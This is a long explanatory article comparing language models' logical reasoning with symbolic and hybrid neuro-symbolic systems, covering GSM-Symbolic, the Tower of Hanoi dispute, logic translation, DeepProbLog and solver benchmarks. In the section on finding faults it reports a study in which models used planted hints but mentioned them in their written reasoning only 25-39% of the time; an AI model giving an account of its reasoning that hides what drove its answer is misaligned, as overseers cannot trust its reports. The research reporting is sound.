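However, BERT answers in a single pass, without a chain of thought, and newer models do much better at simple logic. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises. GPT-5 got every answer right when long random symbols replaced words, but its explanations for 25 of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy still varied with the wording.

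*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested longer reasoning than syllogisms require by giving two frontier models, Sol and Opus, logic circuits of increasing depth. At depth 15, Sol solved all ten circuits without tools and Opus solved six. On much deeper circuits, accuracy fell to about 1% without tools, but was 88% even on the strictest count when the models could write and run code. The test doesn't show whether the models failed because they relied on superficial clues, as BERT did, or because they made slips in a long calculation.

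### New numbers in old sums

The next two experiments came from Apple. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems that developers have often used to measure mathematical reasoning. Because the questions are public, a model may have seen them in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates, filled each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers, and then tested 25 models.

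Most models scored lower on the new versions. Google's small Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, going from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Irrelevant remarks lowered scores the most. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. Remarks like this cut GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1%. The least affected model, o1-preview, dropped from 92.7% to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

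The evidence from changed names and numbers now looks weak. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder and accounted for half of the significant changes. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under another test that critics prefer, though they don't think the point matters much.

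Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of irrelevant remarks, so that result stands, but only for 2024 models. More recent tests suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark that repeats simple questions with slight variations to see whether a model answers consistently. The best models still make mistakes on it, according to *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026).

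False remarks are more dangerous than irrelevant ones. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added authoritative-sounding false statements to medical questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, answered 83.5% of the questions correctly without them and 29.9% with them. The false statements misled OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about 36% of the time at medium effort. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 a little but made Gemini slightly easier to mislead.

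A false laboratory result would have led MYCIN to a wrong conclusion as well. But MYCIN kept its medical rules separate from the facts of the case, so nothing in a patient's notes could change a rule. A language model receives both rules and facts as text, so a false rule in the notes can override what it learned in training.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple's second study started a much larger argument. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution for *n* disks is:

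1. Move the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, by this same method.
2. Move the largest disk to its destination.
3. Move the other *n* − 1 disks on top of it.

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon failed every time as more disks were added. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models always failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help, even though the models then only had to follow instructions.

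*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. One of its complaints, about another puzzle called River Crossing, was plainly right. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle can't be solved, but Apple had counted the models' failures on these versions as errors. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them, and point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The Decoder reported that a Spanish team repeated the study and found that models reliably solved even large River Crossing puzzles once the impossible ones were removed, but still struggled with some of moderate difficulty.

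The argument about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes), so a limit of 64,000 tokens would leave room for 12 disks, or possibly 13. But the collapse came at around eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short, since one had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That can't be the whole explanation, because Apple's checks found that the first wrong move in eight-disk puzzles typically came around move 40.

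Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models had the method available, but not that they could have invented it, since programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online.

Small errors that build up are a better explanation. If a model gets 99% of moves right, and the errors are independent, it will solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. Accuracy seems to collapse suddenly, although the model is equally good at every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea on ten disks, with the labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help. The fall in accuracy was consistent with a build-up of small random errors.

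A constant error rate can't explain everything, though, because at that rate a model that nearly always gets through 31 moves should get through 255 more often than not, and Apple's models did not. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) helps to explain why. It gave models the plan for a long task and found that their accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes led them to make more. Reasoning models were less affected and could carry out much longer tasks.

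Apple also had defenders. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957 and that first-year students routinely solve it. He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes. Tal Linzen of New York University, whose lab got results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that a system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

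The models in Apple's study are now obsolete. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results wrong, blamed a quirk in how older models were trained, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Bubeck works for the company that makes those models and did not cite a new run of the puzzles. But the article also reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models only appear to reason. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks that training has mostly raised the level of difficulty at which models fail, and that they probably still don't learn the underlying algorithm.

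Language models can also get through very long puzzles if people organise the work differently. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It handled each move as a separate small task and compared repeated answers to catch errors. Apple's results are therefore good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures when they worked alone, but not that language models can't reason.

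### Fewer gaps, in less predictable places

Learned systems are clearly less narrow than rule-based ones. MYCIN could not handle Legionnaires' disease at all, while a language model can discuss the disease as well as subjects outside medicine. But the limits of a learned system are harder to predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet went wrong after about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that its training data contained fewer examples of River Crossing. A user of an expert system could at least read its rules to find out what it covered.

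Symbolic and statistical systems have nearly opposite weaknesses when their input changes slightly. An unfamiliar synonym can affect a logic program, though irrelevant facts don't. Language models handle synonyms easily, but an irrelevant detail in an arithmetic problem, such as five of the kiwis being small, could mislead the models of 2024.

### Knowing when to doubt an answer

Half of McCarthy's original complaint was that rule-based systems don't recognize their own limits, and learned systems still have this problem. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Statistical systems already compute probabilities, which seems to make calibration easier, but a language model's probabilities are for the next word, and a false sentence can consist of very likely words.

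Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, put part of the blame on how developers grade models. Many benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know". A model with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly therefore averages 0.25 marks by guessing and zero by admitting it doesn't know, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. One remedy would be to deduct a third of a mark for each wrong answer, which would reduce the average gain from that guess to 0.25 − 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.

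Mohsin and colleagues also prove that every language model must be wrong about something. Their proof starts with a list of all possible models and a list of all possible questions. It defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on, so each model is wrong at least once. But the same proof applies to expert systems and logic programs, so it gives no reason to prefer rules to learning. It also doesn't show how often a system will be wrong about anything that people care about.

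### Finding and repairing a fault

When MYCIN gave bad advice, its builders could trace the advice to particular rules and edit them, but a neural network has no such rules. A reasoning model's chain of thought is an uncertain substitute, because the written steps may not be what produced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

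Newer models vary widely in how much their answers depend on the individual steps they write. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was 88% on grade-school mathematics. Someone could probably find an error in o4-mini's arithmetic by reading its steps, but the other two models' steps could easily be misleading.

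Developers who find a fault in a neural network can't simply edit the line responsible. They usually have to train the network further, which can also change how it handles other problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 word problems that each had one extra clause. It became slightly better at problems of that kind but worse at problems with two extra clauses. Zhang and colleagues knew exactly which clue to remove, but their balanced data repaired only part of BERT's fault.

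Expert systems could be difficult to repair too, as the people who maintained MYCIN and XCON found. Learned systems are much easier to extend in bulk, since a new model can bring thousands of improvements that nobody had to write. But developers can't read the weights to find out what else has changed, so anyone who relies on a model has to test it again after each update.

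## How do hybrid systems work, and where do they break?

A hybrid system gives a neural network the work that nobody can write down as rules, such as reading English or recognising handwriting, and leaves the rest to explicit rules or programs. If the division works, nobody has to link "volume depleted" to "dehydrated" by hand, and the network doesn't have to get 255 moves right in a row. But the two parts have to exchange information, and many failures begin there.

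### Translate, then solve

In the most direct design, a language model formalises a question and a solver derives the answer. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, survey versions that use theorem provers, planners and ordinary Python programs. Here is an invented example. Only nurses may give a certain injection, and Cara is a nurse. May Cara give it? The text doesn't settle the matter, because nurses might need some further permission. A system of this kind would proceed as follows:

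1. The language model picks a vocabulary, such as nurse(X) for "X is a nurse" and inject(X) for "X may give the injection".
2. It translates the two sentences into inject(X) → nurse(X) and nurse(cara).
3. The solver tries to prove inject(cara), and then tries to prove the opposite.
4. Both attempts fail, so the system answers "unknown".

A sound solver makes no mistakes in its deductions, however long the argument. But if the model writes the rule backwards, as nurse(X) → inject(X), the solver produces a valid proof of the wrong answer, that Cara may give the injection.

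Translations that won't run cause less trouble. Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, give the example of a model that writes Sees(Tiger, Mouse) in one statement and Sees(Mouse) in another. A theorem prover rejects this because "sees" can't take two names in one place and one in the other, and the system can send the error message back to the model for another try. The backwards rule about nurses is grammatically valid logic, so it produces no error message.

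*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) explains that researchers therefore often report both the share of translations that run and the share of those that lead to the right answer. The two can differ widely. Thatikonda and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-4-mini, to translate logic problems. On ProofWriter, which supplied most of its training examples, all of its translations ran and 98% of the answers were right. On FOLIO, another set of problems, 62% of the translations ran but only 39% of the answers were right, so more than a third of the translations that ran gave a wrong answer.

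Larger models make both kinds of mistake too. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested five families of models on legal reasoning with the Z3 solver. Claude wrote the best code, but about a quarter of its programs contained errors, mostly from mixing up types of object. The translations also included assumptions that the source text didn't support, for example about obligations that survive a contract. No solver can detect an invented assumption, because it processes all premises the same way.

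People make many of the same mistakes. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) draws part of its error list from an earlier study of 604,000 faulty translations by students, who reversed rules, dropped negations and used the wrong connective. When translating a whole passage, the model can also leave out a statement, make one up or contradict itself.

A sentence can have several correct translations into logic. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, use the example "Every student passed some exam." A model could write passing as a relation between a student and an exam, or as a single property, "passed some exam", or it could bring in grades. All three are faithful to the sentence, but the single property can't record which exam a student passed. If a model uses different versions in different sentences, the solver won't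 connect them, which is the same problem as unlinked synonyms.

Small error rates add up over a passage. Suppose a model translates each sentence correctly with probability 0.97 and the errors are independent. The chance that it gets all 20 sentences of a passage right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Raising the probability for each sentence to 0.99 increases that chance to only 82%.

This calculation can be too pessimistic, because an answer may depend on only three of the 20 sentences, and the chance of getting three right is 91%. But a mistake in one of the other 17 can still affect the answer if it contradicts another statement. In classical logic, every conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover could prove both that Cara may give the injection and that she may not.

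Errors are also rarely independent. A model that misunderstands "only" will probably do so every time, so asking it to translate the passage twice and comparing the results catches random slips but not this kind of error. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two further safeguards. It doesn't let the model enter as a fact anything that the rules are supposed to derive, because otherwise the model could write its expected answer into the premises and the solver would simply return it. It also checks each fact against the source text. In the paper's test on contract questions with a DeepSeek model, this check removed a quarter of the wrong answers that remained despite two matching translations, but the system also answered fewer questions. The checker was itself a language model, so it could repeat the first model's misreading.

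Li and colleagues found that most of the improvement in accuracy came from using a solver for the derivations. The safeguards mainly helped the system withhold doubtful answers, which is still valuable because McCarthy's complaint was partly about programs that don't detect when they have reached their limits.

Using language models to look for bad translations has had mixed results elsewhere. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examined test problems for theorem provers. Some passed automatic checks even though the formal statement didn't match the original problem. Language models caught most of these mismatches but also raised many false alarms, so people still had to review the flagged problems.

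Translating text into logic can also be the wrong approach. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, describes a user who asked a coding agent for a tool to detect contradictions between stored notes. The agent built an elaborate system that turned the notes into logic and compared them with a solver, but weeks of changes failed to make it work. Goedecke thinks the tool should have asked a language model whether the notes conflicted, since no formal method can decide in general whether two English sentences mean the same thing. This is only one anecdote, and Goedecke doesn't test the simpler method. But the solver had little to contribute, because nearly all the difficulty was in understanding the notes.

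### A neural network inside a logic program

A second approach puts the neural network inside the logic program. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends ProbLog with "neural predicates", which let a neural network supply the probabilities of facts.

Their main example adds two handwritten digits. The program is short:

```
nn(m_digit, I, [0,...,9]) :: digit(I,0); ... ; digit(I,9).
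addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,X2), digit(Y,Y2), Z is X2+Y2.
```

The first line specifies that, for any image I, the network's ten outputs are the probabilities that the digit is 0, 1, 2 and so on. The second line defines addition, so the network doesn't have to learn it.

Suppose that the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 1 and 0.1 of being a 7, and the second image 0.8 of being a 2 and 0.2 of being a 7. The program considers every pair:

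| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 14 |

Only one pair adds up to 3, so the probability that the sum is 3 is 0.72. If another pair did too, such as 0 and 3, the program would add its probability.

The training examples give the sum but not the individual digits. If the correct sum is 3, training should raise its probability from 0.72 toward 1. The program works out how much this probability would change if each digit's probability changed a little. The rate is 0.8 for the first image's 1 and 0.9 for the second image's 2. The usual method of training neural networks then adjusts the weights so that both readings become more likely.

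Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that sorted pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and was more accurate. With a small change to the rules and no training on longer numbers, it could also add three-digit numbers, which the ordinary network couldn't do. It was somewhat less accurate on these longer numbers because errors accumulate.

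The gain was clearer in a sorting task. People wrote the sorting procedure, and the network had to learn only whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 without error. An earlier hybrid trained on lists of four sorted only 21% of the 64-number lists correctly.

These are toy problems, and in each one a person already knew the correct rules. Like ProbLog, the method can be slow, since six images of digits allow a million combinations.

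### Right sums, wrong digits

Since nobody tells the network which digit is which, it can learn the wrong digits and still get the sums right. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut: the system gives correct answers that obey the rules, but attaches the wrong meanings to the symbols. They illustrate it with just two training examples, in which images of 4 and 5 have the sum 9, and images of 3 and 2 have the sum 5. The following readings fit both examples equally well:

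| Image | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the shortcut, the network reads 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, which still add up to 9. It reads 3 and 2 as 1 and 4, which still add up to 5. The mistake appears only with a new pair, such as 2 and 5, which the network would read as 4 and 6, so the program would return 10 instead of 7.

More examples would solve this problem. A pair of 2s with the sum 4 forces the network to read 2 correctly, and 3 then follows from the second example. In other cases, no amount of data helps. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two will stop exactly when it should, even if the training data include every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the rule treats both the same way. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning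 Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) also traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules.

The confusion does no harm as long as the rule stays the same. But if someone installs the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive on when there are people in the road. The system's explanations would also be wrong, since it could report stopping for a red light when it had stopped for a pedestrian. Even a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be worthless, because it would apply to whatever the network labels "pedestrian".

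This undermines one of the main attractions of hybrids, that people can read their reasons. It differs from BERT's failure on logic problems, where the network learned a poor substitute for the rules. Here the system follows correct rules, but the names in them don't mean what the programmer intended, and accuracy on the original task can't reveal this.

Labelling some of the digits or pedestrians directly usually helps, and so does training on a second task whose rules treat the confused concepts differently. But labels cost money, and training on sums was appealing partly because it avoided them. According to Marconato and colleagues, nobody has yet found a good remedy that doesn't require much labelling.

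### Propose and check

Many problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. To check a completed Sudoku, for example, a program only has to confirm that no digit repeats in any row, column or box and that the original digits are unchanged. A hybrid system can therefore use a neural network to generate candidate answers and a symbolic program to reject the wrong ones.

If each guess has a 0.1 chance of being right, and the guesses are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With a sound checker, which never accepts a wrong answer, the system succeeds about 88% of the time. Otherwise, the checker rejects every guess, so the system can report that it failed.

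Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a more elaborate version:

1. The network proposes an answer.
2. The checker tests it against the rules and releases it if it passes.
3. If it fails, the checker reports exactly what is wrong, for instance that two cells in row 3 both contain a 5, and the network tries again.
4. After a fixed number of failures, a conventional solver takes over.

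Every answer must pass a symbolic check before it reaches the user, so answers that break the rules don't get through, however unreliable the network is. Evidence for needing this check comes from networks that learned Sudoku from examples. One network, SATNet, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, which gave the player 31 to 42 digits. It solved only 3.2% of puzzles that gave 17 to 34 digits, although the rules were the same. A newer network, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles by generating 4,096 attempts at each one and voting among them, which would leave 10.5% for a symbolic solver to finish.

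Sudoku does not make a strong case for the network, however. Kong and colleagues report that a conventional solver needs about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles, while a network takes around 10 milliseconds, so anyone who has the solver could leave out the network. Propose and check makes more sense where no solver is fast enough, as in some delivery-routing problems and in the search for mathematical proofs. Even there, a check covers only the conditions written into it. A routing checker may confirm that every delivery arrives on time without showing that the route is the shortest.

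The 88% also depends on the guesses being independent. Suppose the network always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is still 0.1, but 20 attempts solve no more problems than one. Real problems fall between these two cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore lets difficulty vary from problem to problem when it predicts how much extra attempts will help, and allows for different models making the same mistakes.

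### When the checker makes mistakes

Checkers are often unsound in practice. Programmers usually check code by running tests, but tests try only some of the possible inputs, so a faulty program can pass. Kong and colleagues cite a system in which GPT-4 improved its code using tests it had written itself. They list the system's 91% score as a "certified" rate, which is too generous by their own standard because passing a few tests doesn't prove a program correct.

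*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the damage. Let *a* be the chance that a proposal is right and *e* the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker accepts all correct proposals, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − *a*)*e* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*)

The table gives some results for a checker that lets through 5% of wrong answers.

| Chance that a proposal is right | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
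|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% |

The same checker that works well on easy problems is nearly useless on very hard ones. This again follows from Bayes' rule, because the harder the problem, the lower the prior probability that a proposed answer is correct.

Extra attempts can therefore make results worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) tested this with two older models that wrote short programs. They solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. The remaining tasks were harder, so a larger share of the later programs that passed the tests were faulty. If a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best policy was to stop early. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that, with many attempts, models produced at least one correct answer to over 95% of the problems in some tests. But majority voting and learned scoring models often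 failed to pick out the correct answer, and they stopped improving before 100 attempts.

A sound checker can also approve an answer to the wrong problem. If a network misreads a 3 as an 8 in a photograph of a Sudoku, the checker may accept a correct solution to the misread puzzle.

### What counts as a hybrid?

Researchers don't agree on which systems belong in this category. De Smet and De Raedt (2025) point out in *Defining neurosymbolic AI* that the field has no generally accepted formal definition, and they propose one. The disagreement matters most for language models that write and run code.

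Gary Marcus counts these models as a success for hybrids. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gives that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and argues that it succeeds because it is neurosymbolic. Part of his evidence is leaked source code, including a 3,167-line file that consists largely of if-then conditions. More generally, he argues that when a model calls code, symbolic AI does an important part of the work. An earlier essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, drew a similar conclusion about two models from 2025.

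Some other researchers use the label "neurosymbolic" in the same way. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes current systems that combine language models with programs, tests and interpreters as increasingly neurosymbolic. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) counts ChatGPT's ability to run code as neurosymbolic, and suggests that the remaining problem is deciding which symbols and program a task needs.

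On another view, these systems are general learned models that happen to use tools. Brooker (2025) argues that writing and running code is compatible with Rich Sutton's warning against hand-built knowledge, because code is a more efficient and reliable way to compute some things. A Python interpreter contains no knowledge of cholera or contract law. MYCIN's rules came from physicians, but the knowledge in a program written by a language model comes mostly from the model's training.

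Marcus had already answered one form of this objection in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, his reply in Noema to Jacob Browning and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun. He wrote that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid," because how a system acquired its abilities is a separate question from how it now works.

Marcus is right that the interpreter does exact work that networks often do badly. The leaked file is weaker evidence, because almost all software contains if-then conditions, and by that standard nearly any product built around a language model would be a hybrid. Marcus also offers no comparison that separates the effect of the surrounding code from the effect of a better model, so the claim that Claude Code improved because of its symbolic parts is untested.

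Kong and colleagues accept that a model with tools is a hybrid, but they don't think access to tools is enough. The model may answer without calling the tool, mistranslate the problem for the tool, or ignore a correct result, so they want a checker that the model can't bypass.

Whether a system is called hybrid or neural can reverse the apparent result of an experiment. In the logic-circuit test described earlier, running code raised accuracy on very deep circuits from about 1% to 88%. This is a large win for hybrids over neural networks if running code makes a system a hybrid, but it shows that neural networks have overcome the problem if running code is just something a capable model does. Kong and colleagues say a purely neural system would refute their position if it broke the rules in fewer than 1% of cases on a suitable test with unfamiliar puzzles. A model that reached that rate by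 writing and running its own Sudoku checker wouldn't count.

We can classify systems by what runs while they answer, as Kong and colleagues do. From here on, a *purely neural* system uses no outside solver, checker or program at that stage, and a *hybrid* is a learned model that does use one, even if the model itself triggers its use. Chain of thought and voting among a model's own answers are both purely neural by this definition. Some of the networks in Yang and colleagues' survey were trained on the output of solvers, but they are still purely neural if they answer without any of these tools.

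Under this convention, Claude Code is a hybrid when it runs a program to get an answer. But if the model wrote the program, its success isn't evidence for hand-written knowledge. Commercial chatbots can also run code in the background, so a test of one isn't evidence for either symbolic or statistical reasoning unless the testers record whether it ran code.

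## Do hybrids beat language models on logic puzzles and legal text?

The results of two hybrids from 2023 strongly supported translating a problem into logic and letting a solver find the answer. Liangming Pan and colleagues built Logic-LM, which ran a solver on the language model's translation and sent any error message back to the model for another try. Theo Olausson and colleagues built LINC, which translated each problem several times and took a majority vote among the solver's answers. *Draft-and-Prune* lists scores for both on ProofWriter, whose problems consist of short, artificial sentences. GPT-4 answered 68% of the questions correctly with a chain of thought, 79% with Logic-LM and 98% with LINC.

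The advantage depended on problems being easy to translate into formal logic. The logic games in AR-LSAT, taken from the American law-school admission test, are much harder to formalise. Logic-LM answered only 20% of them correctly, mainly because two-thirds of its programs gave no answer, while GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting answered 35% correctly. Language models have since become much better at both translating and reasoning, so these results are weak evidence of which approach is ahead now.

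### Where GPT-4o gained from a solver, and where it lost

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) examines which kinds of problem benefit from a solver. Its main model was GPT-4o, which was already old when the paper came out in December 2025.

One of their tests was ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles about a row of two to six houses. The people in the houses differ in name, lunch, favourite colour and so on, and the clues determine who has what. He and Wang give an example with three houses and five clues. If each word stands for a house number, counting from the left, the clues become:

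```
|red − yellow| = 1
spaghetti = yellow
|pizza − red| = 1
Peter = spaghetti − 1
spaghetti = Eric
```

A solver can find the answer by backtracking. Spaghetti can't be in house 1, because Peter lives just to the left of it. If spaghetti is in house 2, so is yellow, and red must be in house 1 or 3. Pizza has to be next to red, which would put it in house 2 as well, but no house has two lunches. So spaghetti is in house 3 with Eric, Peter is in house 2, and Arnold, the third person, is in house 1.

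This puzzle has only 216 possible arrangements. With six houses and six features there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

GPT-4o solved 28.2% of the puzzles with a chain of thought and 71.7% when it wrote Python code that stated the clues and called a constraint solver. On the hard puzzles, the figures were 8.9% and 62.1%. Even CodeLlama, a much weaker model, solved 35.2% of all the puzzles with the solver.

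The result was reversed on EntailmentBank, which tests whether a statement follows from a set of facts written in ordinary English. One of its sentences describes how plants reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide by absorbing it. GPT-4o scored 81.8% with a chain of thought and 27.4% when it translated the problem into Prolog.

He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem requires a lot of search but leaves little unstated. A zebra puzzle states every fact needed to solve it, while an argument in ordinary English often omits a rule because every reader knows it. A language model can supply the missing rule as it reasons, but a Prolog program can't. Their arithmetic results also fit this account. On ordinary grade-school problems, GPT-4o scored 94.6% with a chain of thought and 87.7% with Python. When the problems contained numbers of up to seven digits, it scored 69.1% with a chain of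 thought and 75.7% with Python.

The explanation is plausible, but the two main results don't test it under the same conditions. For the zebra puzzles, GPT-4o saw a worked example that turned each sentence into one line of code, but for EntailmentBank it saw none. Without the example, its programs solved only 38.1% of the zebra puzzles in Python and 28.9% in Prolog, so most of the gain came from the example, which stopped GPT-4o from writing its own step-by-step procedure and leaving out steps. A similar example might have helped on EntailmentBank, but He and Wang did not try one.

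Solvers can also fail when the search is large. GPT-4o's Prolog programs solved 70% of the puzzles with four houses and five features, but none with four houses and six features. Translation errors are unlikely to cause such an abrupt drop, so the programs probably ran out of time.

### Newer models and larger puzzles

Small models from 2025 still score higher on ZebraLogic with a solver than without one. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) tested several such models alone and in three hybrids: Logic-LM, the later Logic.py, and their own NeuralExactCover. In NeuralExactCover, the language model translates each clue into a call to one of a few prepared functions, and a solver looks for arrangements that satisfy all the translated clues. The model revises its translation if the solver finds no arrangement, which means the translation is too strict,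 or several, which means it is too loose.

This hybrid solved 97.9% of the puzzles with Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model. It solved 95.0% with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 70.9% for that Qwen3 model alone.

That last comparison is probably unfair to the plain model, which was limited to 4,096 tokens per puzzle. Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the model, reports a score of 90.0% without a solver. If that figure is right, the solver added about 5 points rather than 24. Qwen also reports 52.6% for a later version of GPT-4o, nearly twice the baseline that He and Wang used.

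The token limit seems to have lowered the hybrid's score too, although the paper's appendix describes the limit as applying only to the plain models. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, NeuralExactCover solved 33.5% of ZebraLogic's largest puzzles. Skaisgiris and colleagues then made a harder set, ZebraExtreme, and raised the limit to 30,720 tokens. The same hybrid solved 94% of the easier half of the new puzzles, even though all of them were larger than the ones it had failed on.

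Across all of ZebraExtreme, whose puzzles have up to eight houses and ten features, the hybrid with gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75%. The best plain model solved 1.25%, and without the solver, gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens on every puzzle before giving an answer. This is strong evidence that a solver helps small models with very large searches. It doesn't show where the best models of 2026 would fail, because Skaisgiris and colleagues tested no model with more than about 30 billion parameters.

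Their hybrid also relies on each puzzle having exactly one solution. *Draft-and-Prune* does much the same on AR-LSAT. It writes up to 20 translations of a question and discards any under which no answer, or more than one, is correct. With GPT-4, this raised accuracy from 45% to 78%. Outside puzzles and exams, problems often have several acceptable answers or none, so a system can't rely on this check.

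The AR-LSAT results for newer models show the benefit of a solver shrinking as the plain model improves. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Chain of thought | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 78.0 |
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0 | 93.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7 | 95.4 |

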